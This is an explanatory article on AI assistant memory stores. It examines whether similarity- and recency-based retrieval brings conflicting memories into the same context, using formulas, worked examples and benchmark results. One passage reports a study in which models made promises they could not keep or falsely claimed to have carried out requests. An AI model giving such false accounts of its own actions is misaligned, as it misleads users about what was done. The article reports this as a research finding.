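# Whether relevance-based memory retrieval keeps an AI assistant's conflicting memories apart

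## What an assistant's memory is, and what it takes for a conflict to surface

An AI assistant with persistent memory can use what a user told it in earlier conversations. As the stored material grows over months, parts of it eventually conflict. A user may move house, go back to eating meat, or misremember a date, or the assistant may promise one thing in May and something incompatible in July. Since the assistant reads only a few of its memories at a time, conflicting ones might almost never turn up together, and the assistant might never have to reconcile them. Whether this happens depends on how the memory works.

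### Why a language model needs a memory store

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Talking to the model does not change it. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, all of Claude's information comes from either its training or the current context. The context is the text the model reads to produce one reply, and it consists of the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. The model keeps nothing from the exchange after it replies, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous only because the software resends the earlier messages with every new one. In OpenAI's example, a knock-knock joke, the developer has to resend "knock knock" and "Who's there?" along with "Orange",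 because otherwise the model would receive "Orange" without the rest of the joke.

So to know on Thursday what a user said on Tuesday, an assistant needs a memory store outside the model. A memory store holds saved facts, notes or past messages that the assistant can draw on in later conversations. In the version Anthropic sketches, the user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and on Thursday the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message.

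Assistants usually store a lot and read only a little of it into the context at a time, even though the largest Claude models accept up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, more than most people's chats would fill. But even a large context is wiped between sessions, as the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and the computation needed for a reply grows with the square of the context's length. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context fills, an effect known as context rot. Every token also costs money. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), from Mem0, a company that sells memory software, reports that its own method uses under 7,000 tokens per retrieval, while reading everything uses more than 25,000.

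### How retrieval picks a few memories

Suppose a user has told her assistant four things over the past year: that she eats no meat, that she has started eating chicken again, that she drives a 2014 Golf, and that her sister lives in Leeds. When she asks what to cook tonight, the software has to find the useful notes, although none of them contains the word "cook".

It does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together; one of the models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* turns any text into 1,536 numbers. To compare two embeddings **a** and **b**, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

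cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an invented example, the request about dinner scores 0.46 with the note about eating no meat, 0.44 with the note about chicken, and around 0.1 with the notes about the car and the sister. Top-k retrieval then places only the k highest-scoring memories in the context. With k = 2, both notes about food go in, so the context contains a contradiction. With k = 1, only the note about eating no meat goes in, and the model suggests lentils without receiving the note about chicken.

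Real systems follow the same steps with more memories. *CALMem* (2026), a design for conversational assistants, scores every stored piece of text against the request, drops those below 0.4 and returns the best five. It was designed for stores of up to about 100,000 pieces. At that size a reply draws on one piece in twenty thousand, which is much of the reason the suspicion that retrieval keeps conflicting memories apart sounds plausible. However, *CALMem* keeps explicit facts, such as a preferred programming language, in a separate table that the assistant reads whatever the request is about, so those facts don't have to be selected by relevance.

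Cosine similarity measures whether two texts share a subject, but it is a poor guide to whether they agree. *MOLDCAST* (2026), a paper on searching for contradictions, gives the example of a town that "had 1,200 residents in 2010". A paraphrase of that sentence lies close to it in the embedding space, and so does a sentence that gives the figure as 1,400. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) measured this effect on 98 labelled pairs of facts. Contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original fact and duplicates 0.800, both far above the 0.477 for unrelated new facts. The difference between contradictions and duplicates means very little, because the sample had only 22 contradictions and 32 duplicates.

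No tuning of the score will fix this, for a geometrical reason. If two texts each score 0.95 with a third, they must score at least 0.805 with each other because of the angles between them. But two texts that each contradict a third don't have to contradict each other. The 1,200 sentence and the paraphrase both contradict the 1,400 sentence, yet they agree completely.

### The conjecture and its three conditions

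The conjecture is that because retrieval selects memories by their relevance to the current request, contradictory memories seldom appear in the same context, so nothing forces the assistant to reconcile them. If this is right, an assistant could hold contradictory memories for years and still be fluent and sensible in every conversation.

For a conflict to come to light while the assistant is answering, three conditions must all hold:

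1. Both memories survive in the store.
2. Retrieval brings both into the context for the same request (co-retrieval).
3. The model notices that they clash.

This division is an editorial device for sorting the evidence in the sections that follow, not an established taxonomy. In terms of probability it is just a chain:

P(confronted) = P(both survive) × P(both retrieved, given that both survive) × P(noticed, given that both are retrieved)

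If each factor were 0.7, the assistant would confront about a third of its conflicts. The conjecture is that the middle factor is small, but conflicts can also go unconfronted because of the other factors. If the software overwrote the old memory, no inconsistency remains for retrieval to hide. If both memories were in the context and the model ignored the clash, the failure came after retrieval, when the model read them.

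A correct answer also doesn't prove that the assistant confronted a conflict between its memories. An assistant that retrieves only the newer of two stored addresses gives the right one without having to reconcile them.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SubtleMemory*, separate failures along much the same lines, into preserving memories, retrieving them and answering from them. They hide related statements in long conversation histories, let a memory system process the history normally, and compare its answers with those of a model that receives the relevant conversations directly, bypassing storage and retrieval. With GPT-5.4 writing the answers, the memory systems handled between 14.6% and 50.4% of the contradictory cases correctly, compared with 68.7% when the model received the original conversations. Storage and retrieval therefore account for much of the trouble, but nearly a third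 of the cases failed even when the model had all the evidence. When the statements differed only by time or situation, the model that received the conversations directly handled 94.6% of cases correctly.

The effect of separation alone is harder to isolate. The closest thing to a direct test uses documents instead of memories. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in the files of 11 due-diligence tasks and had three models write reports on the red flags. Either a single agent read the files, or a lead agent had to delegate the reading to workers, each with its own context, and write from their reports. When one worker read both figures, the team flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for the single agent on the same cases. When different workers read the two figures, the team flagged 10.0% and the single agent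 18.9%. So splitting a pair between contexts does seem to hide the conflict. But the single agent had read both figures in 50.2% of all cases and flagged only 16.2%, so having both figures in one context was usually not enough.

The three conditions cover conflicts that come up during an answer, but an assistant can also meet a conflict earlier, when it saves a memory. *Memanto* (2026), a memory system for long-running agents, compares each new memory with similar ones of the same type. If the store has a project deadline of April 15 and the new entry gives May 1, the agent must replace the old date, keep it, or save both with a warning. The current version of Mem0 is instead a store-all memory, one that adds every statement and never replaces or retires an old one. It relies on retrieval to rank the current fact higher. This design nearly guarantees that the first condition is met, so whether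 a conflict surfaces depends on the other two.

A conflict can also surface during background summarising. A program that condenses a month of notes may read two conflicting notes together, even if no single request would have retrieved both. It may also drop one of them without comment, which removes the conflict without anyone deciding how to resolve it.

### Five kinds of conflict

Memory conflicts differ a lot in how easily retrieval separates the contradictory memories and in what the assistant should do about them. The table combines the three kinds of conflict in *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) with the two in *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

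| Kind of conflict | Earlier memory | Later memory | What a good reply goes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| True update | Lives in New York | Has moved to San Francisco | San Francisco |
| False contradiction of a stable fact | Was born in Lyon | A later remark wrongly gives Nantes as the birthplace | Lyon |
| Preferences under different conditions | Drinks coffee in the morning | Drinks milk in the evening | Either, depending on the hour |
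| Implied update | Lives in Seattle | Is setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland | Portland |
| Propagated conflict | Cycles to work every day | Broke a leg playing basketball | No cycling until the leg heals |

The move to San Francisco and the muddled birthplace are direct conflicts, meaning that two memories give incompatible values for the same attribute of the same thing. In both cases, a newer value differs from an older one. The older address, New York, is a superseded value that was once true and has been replaced, but the older birthplace, Lyon, is still correct. A rule that the newest statement wins therefore gets the address right and the birthplace wrong. It would also delete the morning coffee, although coffee and milk do not conflict once the time of day is attached.

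In the Seattle case, both memories still concern one attribute, the user's home city, but the user never announces the move, so someone has to infer it from the fact that people do not usually set up utilities in a city where they do not live.

In the broken leg example, the new memory is about health and the old one is about commuting, and only general knowledge about legs and bicycles connects them. A request for a commuting plan is close in subject to the cycling memory and far from the basketball injury. So the conjecture looks much stronger for propagated conflicts like this one than for two addresses, which share a subject and tend to score alike. Better embeddings help a little here, because they absorb some knowledge of the world during training. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark built on such hidden links, argues that the help is limited because an embedding can capture a link,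 such as the one between grapefruit and a medicine it interferes with, only if that link left a trace in the training text.

Some conflicts between memories have no right answer. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 such conflicts for *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*. In some, the user takes up an exercise routine, drops it and tries again, without ever settling. In others, two sources disagree, such as the user's own account and an official record, and it is unclear which has authority. An assistant that picks one value has failed, even if the value is plausible. It should instead lay out the alternatives, ask a question or suggest something easy to undo. To do any of these, it has to see that there is more than one memory to choose from.

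### What the user said and what the assistant promised

All the examples so far concern the user. An assistant also has a record of the advice it gave, the positions it stated and the promises it made. It might tell a user in March that a clause in her lease is unenforceable and in June that she had better comply with it. Such advice, positions and promises are the commitments in the conjecture, and they behave differently from facts.

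*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats a promise as a commitment in which the assistant, as debtor, owes the user, as creditor, an action once some condition holds, within some window of time, unless something releases the assistant. A second promise therefore does not cancel the first the way a new address cancels the old one. If the two are incompatible, the assistant owes both and needs to go back to the user.

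An assistant can keep a promise about a later session ("I'll remember next time") only if it has a memory store and the promise is written there. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored if the assistant calls the necessary tool in the same turn. They gave 293 follow-up requests to four small open-weight models with no tools and no description of their situation, and 45.9% of the replies contained an impossible promise or a false report that the request had been carried out. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, made the same errors in 4.4% of its replies. Every model they tested made some unanchored promises. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that, without external memory, a model that gave harmful advice yesterday is in no way committed to correcting it today.

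Memory software has often handled the assistant's own statements poorly. Mem0 admits that its older version often ignored assistant statements such as "I've booked your flight for March 3" and stored only what the user had said. After the company changed this, its score on questions about such statements rose from 46.4 to 98.2 on LongMemEval, a standard test of long-term memory.

Existing memory benchmarks, too, mainly describe the user, as Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) observe in *DyadMem*. They add a separate category for how a particular assistant should work with a particular person, such as its role, its procedures and the rules it has picked up from corrections. Across both categories, the sixteen open-weight models they tested extracted on average 15% of the memories in the human-checked answer key, and four proprietary models extracted 18%. When an assistant has made two conflicting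 promises, then, retrieval may often have no chance to surface the conflict, because one of the promises was never stored.

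## How similarity, recency and a size limit choose the memories

The retrieval software scores each stored memory for the current request and places the few with the highest scores in the context. In its basic form, it never compares memories with each other, so it neither looks for contradictions nor avoids them. Two conflicting memories therefore enter the same context whenever both score high enough on the same request.

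### One retrieval, step by step

When a user asks what to cook tonight, the software computes an embedding only for her question, because it already computed one for each memory when saving it. It then scores and sorts the memories and adds those above the cutoff to the context as ordinary text alongside her message. The language model receives those few memories with no indication of which ones ranked just below the cutoff.

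The size limit usually lets through only a few memories. Memory Bank, Google's memory service for agents, returns three by default, according to Google Cloud's *Fetch memories*. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) used five for most of its comparisons. Other systems set a token limit and add memories until the next one would not fit, so one long memory can take the space of several short ones.

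When retrieval is limited to k memories, both members of a conflicting pair are included if at most k − 2 other memories score higher than the lower-scoring member. With Google's default of three, that member is still included if one unrelated memory scores above it, but is excluded if two do.

Most deployed memory systems use cosine similarity as the default score, according to Yuan and colleagues. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Only direction matters, so (6, 8), which points the same way as (3, 4), also scores 0.96 with (4, 3). Google's service instead sorts by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. When all embeddings have length 1, both measures rank the memories in the same order, because the squared distance between two embeddings is exactly 2 − 2cos (Schubert, 2021, *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*).

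### Why two values for one attribute score alike

When people ask about a fact, they normally name the thing and the attribute but not the value, since the value is what they want to know. Murshed (2026) calls such questions value-agnostic in *StaleBench*, a test of outdated facts in agent memories, and gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan. The agent's store has one sentence that gives his team as Bora-Hansgrohe and a later, otherwise identical one that gives it as TotalEnergies. Someone then asks which team he rides for now. The sentences differ only in the team name, and the question contains neither name, so anything in it that matches one sentence also matches the other. On 468 real facts that had changed over time, ranking by cosine similarity put an outdated value first 53% of the time, about the same as chance.

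Matching words instead of embeddings doesn't help. The standard formula for keyword search is BM25, which grew out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others in the 1970s and 1980s. It adds up a contribution from every word w that the request q shares with the memory m:

BM25(q, m) = Σ IDF(w) · f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − β + β·L/L̄))

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In the first line, f is the number of times the word occurs in the memory, L is the memory's length and L̄ is the average length in the store. The constant k₁ (often 1.2) controls how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score, and β (often 0.75) controls how much the score is reduced for long memories. The second line gives rare words more weight. N is the number of memories and n is the number that contain the word. In a store of 1,000 memories, a name that occurs in two of them has a weight of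 6.0, while a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7.

Both sentences about Sagan contain the same words from the question, once each. BM25 therefore gives them the same score if they are equally long, and which one ranks higher might depend on something as trivial as whether the software counts "Bora-Hansgrohe" as one word or two.

BM25 works poorly when the request and the memory use different words. "What should I cook tonight?" shares no word with "eats no meat", so that memory scores zero. Many systems therefore use both BM25 and embedding search. The open-source assistant OpenClaw runs them side by side and merges the results (*Memory search*), with default weights of 0.7 for the embedding score and 0.3 for BM25 (*Technical reference*). This generally improves the search, but it does little to separate memories that directly conflict. If both methods score Sagan's two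 teams almost alike, their weighted totals will also be close.

The similarity between two statements does depend on their wording. People rarely repeat a full name in every sentence, so Murshed also tested statements that give the full name once and a short form afterwards. For example, an agent might store a statement beginning "Marcelo Ebrard serves as" and later one beginning "Ebrard now occupies the office of", each naming a different position. Much of the similarity between such statements comes from the repeated name, so they are less similar when the name is shortened.

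### What an embedding registers of a contradiction

The 98 labelled pairs in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* suggest that similarity scores cannot reliably distinguish contradictions from duplicates. The average scores are nearly equal, and the ranges overlap almost completely, from 0.53 to 1.00 for contradictions and from 0.49 to 1.00 for duplicates. This makes sense because changing a timeout from 1,800 seconds to 3,600 leaves the rest of the sentence intact, whereas a duplicate may be a paraphrase that replaces nearly every word.

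The paper summarizes the overlap with an AUROC of 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The abstract presents 0.59 as a comparison of contradictions with duplicates, but the results section computes it by comparing duplicates with everything else: 22 contradictions, 22 unrelated new facts and 22 statements labelled for merging with the original. The unrelated facts raise the figure because they are easy to tell from duplicates, while the statements for merging, which have a mean similarity of 0.938, lower it. The paper's published score thresholds imply that the figure for duplicates against contradictions alone is close to 0.5.

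The sample is small and was scored with only one embedding model. The author works for the company behind MemStrata, the memory product that the paper proposes as the solution to this problem. The exact averages therefore don't deserve much weight. But university researchers with no memory product to promote ran into the same difficulty while trying to build a search engine for contradictions.

In *SPARSECL*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) set out to search a large collection for passages that contradict a given one. They argue against using cosine similarity for this because similarity, unlike contradiction, carries over from one pair of passages to the next. This is the geometrical argument from the previous section, with the town of 1,200 residents.

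Their remedy is to train a second embedding in which a passage and its contradiction differ in only a few of the numbers, but differ there strongly. A measure called Hoyer sparsity captures this. For the difference **x** between two embeddings of d numbers each, it is

H(**x**) = (√d − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σ xᵢ²) / (√d − 1)

With d = 4, the difference (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sparsity of 1 and (½, ½, ½, ½) has a sparsity of 0. The search then ranks passages by cosine similarity, to find those on the same subject, plus a multiple of the sparsity H, to pick out those that disagree.

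Before this training, an ordinary embedding model gave a median sparsity of 0.212 for random pairs of sentences, 0.211 for paraphrases and 0.211 for contradictions, so the measure did not distinguish contradictions from the other pairs. After training, the median was still 0.212 for random pairs but rose to 0.281 for paraphrases and 0.632 for contradictions. The method found contradictions far better than cosine alone on two of the three test collections.

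That success came partly from recognising passages that sound like contradictions, whatever they were supposed to contradict. GPT-4 had written the contradictions in those two collections, and *MOLDCAST* found that they can be recognised by their style. When *MOLDCAST* replaced what the trained embedding encoded about each query with an average over all queries, *SPARSECL* kept 63% of its advantage over cosine on one of the collections and 28% on the other.

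*MOLDCAST* proposes a different score. It describes each text by a number of learned slots. For each slot c, a text has a commitment a_c between 0 and 1, which expresses whether it fills the slot, and a value v_c, which expresses what it fills it with. The clash between a query q and a stored passage d is

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ a_c(q) · a_c(d) · |v_c(q) − v_c(d)|²

The clash is large only if both texts fill the same slot with different values. Two texts can each be far from a third and still have the same value, so the argument against cosine does not apply to this score. The test used pairs of real Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit. Each query paraphrased one sentence in a pair, and the task was to rank the contradicting sentence above the paraphrased one. Every sentence was the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another, so style could not reveal the right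 answer. Cosine similarity succeeded for 1.2% of queries, *SPARSECL* for 12.1% and *MOLDCAST* for 39.9%. Even *MOLDCAST* seems to have learned something quite narrow. Its values identify the numbers in a sentence but ignore their size, so 6 clashes with 7 as much as with 90.

The 1.2% means that cosine similarity almost always ranks the agreeing sentence ahead of the contradicting one. The contradicting one is usually right behind it, though, so the figure doesn't support the conjecture. The paper also reports NDCG@10, a ranking score that, for a query with a single right answer, is 1/log₂(1 + rank), or zero if the answer ranks below tenth. Second place scores 0.63 and third place 0.50. Cosine averaged 0.535 in a collection of 41,888 sentences. With almost no first places, an average that high is possible only if the contradiction made the top ten for at least 84% of queries. Cosine similarity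 is therefore very good at retrieving contradictory sentences together, even though it is very poor at detecting that they contradict each other.

A memory system could use a contradiction score to find conflicting memories, but it would have to retrieve memories as usual and then run a second search with each retrieved memory as the query. Contradiction-scoring methods look for the opposite of a statement, and a user's request is usually a question or a task, which has no opposite.

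### How far the weaker memory can fall behind

The evidence so far concerns the similarity between two memories, or between a memory and a near copy of it. Retrieval depends on how each memory scores against the request. These quantities have an exact mathematical relationship.

Let t be the similarity of the request q to a memory a, and let s be the similarity of a to its contradiction b. Each similarity is the cosine of an angle, so the angle between q and a is arccos t and the angle between a and b is arccos s. Going from q to b by way of a can't be shorter than going directly, so the angle between q and b is at most the sum of those two angles. Cosine falls as an angle grows from 0° to 180°. Therefore

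cos(q, b) ≥ cos(arccos t + arccos s)

The school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, with sin(arccos t) = √(1 − t²), turns this into

cos(q, b) ≥ ts − √((1 − t²)(1 − s²))

Schubert derives this floor and a matching ceiling, which has a plus sign in place of the minus. The product ts lies halfway between them.

| Request to first memory (t) | First memory to its contradiction (s) | Lowest possible score of the contradiction | Midpoint | Highest possible |
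|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.46 | 0.81 | −0.15 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

Suppose a request matches the first memory well, with t = 0.80. If the contradiction is a one-word edit of that memory, with s = 0.95, it must score at least 0.57 against the request, which is enough to pass a filter like the one in *CALMem*, which drops everything below 0.4. At s = 0.81, about the average for contradictions in the MemStrata sample, the minimum falls to 0.30, so the filter could in principle drop the contradiction. The minimum is of little use for a looser request, like the one about dinner that scored 0.46 with the note about eating no meat. It is above zero only if t² + s² is greater than 1.

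However, the floor is a worst case. The exact score of b is ts + c√((1 − t²)(1 − s²)), where c is a number between −1 and 1 that measures whether the change from a to b points towards the request or away from it. The score reaches the floor only when c = −1, meaning the change points directly away from the request. For two random directions in 1,536 dimensions, c would typically be within about 0.03 of zero, and b would score almost exactly ts. Real embeddings aren't random, but there is no obvious reason for c to be far from zero when the question leaves out the value. The midpoints in the table are therefore better guesses than the floors. At the midpoint for a one-word edit, the contradiction scores only 0.04 below the memory it contradicts.

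When the request mentions a value, as in "a vegetarian dinner" instead of "dinner", it becomes more similar to the note about eating no meat and less similar to the note about chicken, so c is probably negative for the chicken note. If only one of the two notes reaches the context, it will tend to be the one that agrees with the assumption in the request, and the assistant will have no reason to question that assumption.

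Even a contradictory memory that scores at the midpoint can fail to be retrieved. At s = 0.81 it scores about 0.15 below its partner, and whether that gap excludes it depends on how many other memories score in between. There may be none in a store of thirty notes, but dozens about food alone in a store of 100,000.

### How recency can split a pair

Similarity takes no account of time, and a user's latest statement is usually the one to go by. Most designs that deal with this trace back to the work of Park and colleagues in *Generative Agents* (2023), which built characters who live in a simulated village, plan their days and talk to each other. Each character's memory is a long list of observations, and the software scores every one of them by

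score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the character's current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the software saves the memory, such as 2 for "cleaning up the room" and 8 for "asking your crush out on ...". Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. The software rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds them with all weights set to 1, and puts the highest-scoring memories into the context until it is full. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

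Recency is multiplied by 0.995 every hour, so it halves every 5.8 days. A memory last used a day ago has a recency of 0.89, and one last used 30 days ago has 0.03. The effect on a conflicting pair depends on how the score combines recency with similarity. The four notes from the previous section can illustrate this, with invented similarities, ages and importance ratings. The note about eating no meat is 30 days old, and the note about chicken is one day old. The user also mentioned her car two hours ago and her sister five hours ago. She now asks what to cook.

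| Note | Age | Similarity | Recency | Plain sum | Rescaled sum | Rescaled, with importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats no meat | 30 days | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.49 (4th) | 1.00 (3rd) | 2.00 (2nd) |
| Has started eating chicken again | 1 day | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.33 (1st) | 1.84 (1st) | 2.59 (1st) |
| Drives a 2014 Golf | 2 hours | 0.11 | 0.99 | 1.10 (2nd) | 1.05 (2nd) | 1.05 (4th) |
| Sister lives in Leeds | 5 hours | 0.09 | 0.98 | 1.07 (3rd) | 0.98 (4th) | 1.23 (3rd) |

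Ranked by similarity alone, the two notes about food come first and second, so k = 2 retrieves both. The plain sum adds recency to similarity without rescaling either, as does the *Time-weighted vector store retriever* in LangChain, a popular software library for building on language models. Under this sum, the note about eating no meat comes last, behind notes about a car and a sister, so even k = 3 would leave it out. The assistant then suggests chicken without seeing the conflict. That is probably the right suggestion here, but the same calculation would also leave out a note about a peanut allergy.

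*Generative Agents* separates the two notes much less drastically because it rescales similarity and recency to run from 0 to 1. In a plain sum, recency has far more influence, since it runs across nearly its whole range while the similarities here run only from 0.09 to 0.46. After rescaling, the old note still misses the top two, but only by 0.05, and setting k = 3 retrieves both notes. Adding importance, with ratings of 6 for the note about eating no meat, 5 for chicken, 3 for the sister and 2 for the car, returns both food notes to the top two.

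Rescaling makes a memory's score depend on the rest of the store. Suppose the store also contains a note of an earlier conversation about what to cook, with a similarity of 0.90 to the new request. That note sets the top of the scale, so the relevance of "eats no meat" drops from 1.00 to 0.46. Neither member of the conflicting pair has changed, but the older one now scores well below the memory about the car.

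Recency splits a pair like this only if it has enough weight. Murshed tests the version similarity + λ · d^age, in which the recency term can differ by at most λ between two memories. The note about eating no meat leads the note about the car by 0.35 in similarity, so if λ is below 0.35, the note about the car can never rank higher, however old the other note gets. In the plain sum, λ is 1, and the note about eating no meat stays ahead of a car note written this minute until it is three and a half days old. Lighter weights may well be the norm where someone has tuned them for accuracy. With the weight that Murshed settled on, the current and an outdated value still both reached the top five for 94% of questions.

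OpenClaw's time decay is gentler. It is optional and multiplies a note's score instead of adding to it, with a half-life of 30 days. Applied to the similarities in the table, it would lower the 30-day-old note from 0.46 to 0.23, still twice the score of the note about the car. The old note would have to be about two months old to score as low as the car note. OpenClaw also exempts its main memory file from decay, so facts in that file don't lose score as they age.

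At the other extreme, the documentation for LangChain's retriever demonstrates a very steep decay. The store contains "hello world" from yesterday and "hello foo" from just now, and a search for "hello world" returns "hello foo". Raising the decay to its maximum, however, gives every memory a recency of zero, so the ranking again depends only on similarity.

### Why an outdated memory can count as recent

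In both *Generative Agents* and LangChain, recency measures the time since the software last retrieved a memory, not the time since the user said it. Memories in frequent use therefore stay fresh, as LangChain's documentation notes. This seems sensible for a simulated villager, since people also remember best what they keep thinking about. But when two memories conflict, the older one can get the higher recency score if the software retrieved it more recently.

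Suppose a user mentioned her new address ten days ago and that note hasn't been retrieved since. Yesterday she asked about the weather at home, and only her old address was retrieved. Today the old address has a recency of 0.89 and the new one 0.30, so the scheme now favours the outdated address, and each further use of it widens the gap. If one request instead retrieves both addresses, their recency becomes equal, and only similarity and importance can separate them until one is retrieved without the other. This kind of recency weighting therefore tends to repeat the last outcome, whether that was retrieving both addresses or only one.

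### Reranking and repeated notes

Many systems add another pass after the first ranking. The simplest sorts the retrieved memories by date. Murshed's version takes the best matches by similarity and puts the newest first. This puts TotalEnergies ahead of Bora-Hansgrohe, but both stay in the context because the software only reorders memories it has already selected. Sorting by date can include one memory of a pair and leave out the other only if the software sorts a larger pool and makes the cut afterwards.

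A language model can also do the reranking. Yuan and colleagues pooled the ten best memories by cosine with the ten best by BM25 and had GPT-5.2 choose five. On questions about long conversations, answers based on this selection were right 77.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for cosine alone and 57.1% for BM25 alone. However, the reranking model may receive two conflicting memories among its twenty candidates and pass on only one. Because its output is only a ranking, the assistant gets no indication that another memory contradicts the one it received.

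Another kind of reranking does compare memories with each other. It goes by the name of maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, and its purpose is to avoid filling the context with near-copies. After choosing the best memory, the software picks each further one by the highest value of

μ · (relevance to the request) − (1 − μ) · (similarity to the closest memory already chosen)

Suppose the software has already chosen the memory "eats no meat". The contradicting note about chicken has a relevance of 0.79 and a similarity of 0.95 to the chosen memory, while a note about a new oven has a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.30. With μ = 0.7, the chicken note scores 0.553 − 0.285 = 0.27 and the oven note scores 0.42 − 0.09 = 0.33, so the software picks the oven note and drops the contradiction as if it were a duplicate. A filter against duplicates will also remove contradictions if they are as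 similar to a fact as its duplicates are. OpenClaw offers this kind of reranking, with a default μ of 0.7, but leaves it off unless the user turns it on.

Leaving the diversity filter off also has a drawback, because repeated notes can crowd out one that contradicts them. A store-all memory adds a new entry each time a user repeats herself. If she has mentioned ten times that she eats no meat and once that she has started eating chicken, all eleven notes will score nearly the same, and small differences in wording will decide which five are retrieved. If all eleven were equally likely to be retrieved, the note about chicken would be left out six times in eleven. Turning the filter on would remove most of the repeats, but it would apply the same penalty to the note about chicken.

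## How often both sides of a direct contradiction are retrieved

When someone asks about an attribute that has two stored values, both values should score about equally, so both should usually reach the context. In the basic setup of StaleBench, the test behind the Peter Sagan example, the top five memories included both a current and an outdated value for more than 93% of questions. This held whether the ranking used keywords, embeddings, or embeddings with recency. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a different memory system and found an outdated value in only 6 of 43 contexts. Both results can be right because the tests differ in almost everything that affects retrieval.

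### How StaleBench counts conflicting pairs

Murshed built the test from TempLAMA, a dataset of Wikidata facts that records which value was true in each year from 2010 to 2020. The facts include an athlete's team, a company's owner and a party's chair. Of 5,839 facts, 892 had only one value in any given year and changed value at least once. Murshed used 424 of these for tuning and the other 468 for the test.

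Software turned each value into a short sentence and stored the sentences in chronological order. The sentences don't mention the year, which is recorded separately in the store. The 468 test facts produced 995 sentences, and 423 of the facts had exactly two versions. Each fact has one value-agnostic question, like the one about Sagan's team. The current value is the one Wikidata gives for the final year, so nobody had to judge which of two statements was out of date.

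Contamination@5 measures co-retrieval as the share of questions for which the top five memories contain both a current and an outdated version of the fact. A low score isn't necessarily good, because a system can score zero by retrieving only outdated versions. Murshed also always reports how often the top five included the current version.

With a store-all memory, contamination@5 was 99.1% for BM25, 97.4% for cosine similarity and 93.6% for cosine with recency weighting. The rates are so high because the top five results have room for both sides of a contradiction. If the store has two sentences about Sagan's team and 993 about other facts, the two about Sagan will usually rank first and second.

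### Why sorting by date leaves the contradiction in place

Cosine similarity alone ranked the current value first for 46.4% of questions. When Murshed added two lines of code to sort the top two memories by date, this rose to 92.5%. But the sort didn't change which five memories were in the context, so contamination@5 stayed at 97.4%. With a different embedding model, contamination@5 was 94.9%.

The improvement also shows that the two versions rank close together. Sorting affected only the top two memories, so the current version must have been in second place for about 46% of questions. The memory ahead of it was almost always an outdated version, since cosine's top result was about a different fact for only 0.6% of questions. There is no obvious reason why the current version would come first and an outdated one second much less often. So even a system that retrieved two memories instead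 of five would probably get both versions most of the time.

For the 45 facts with three or more versions, sorting by date put the current value first only 53.3% of the time, because both of the top two memories could be outdated. Sorting also needs reliable dates. When Murshed shuffled the dates across the store, the rate fell to 48.4%, barely better than not sorting.

### What deployed memory systems return

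Those figures come from stores that keep every sentence word for word, but real products process what they save, so Murshed ran 150 of the facts (329 statements) through three deployed memory systems and one research method. The deployed systems are Mem0, which appears below in two versions; Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the commercial memory service Zep; and LangMem, LangChain's memory library. The research method is ERASE, a published method that Murshed rebuilt from its description.

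All of these systems use a language model to process incoming statements. Murshed used either Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model from 2024, or the larger GLM-4.6. Qwen2.5 also generated the answers in the last column, using the five memories that each system returned. The third column shows results for the same test with statements that shorten a name after its first use.

| System | Both versions in top five | Same, with short names | Correct answers (full names) |
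|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine search | 97.3% | 92.7% | 57.3% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 94.7% | 82.0% | 62.7% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 (older) | 59.3% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 94.7% | 82.0% | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 12.0% | 15.3% | 89.3% |
| LangMem with Qwen2.5 | 17.3% | 21.3% | 83.3% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 75.3% | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| ERASE with Qwen2.5 | 10.0% | 16.0% | 86.7% |
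| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 6.0% | 24.0% | 98.0% |

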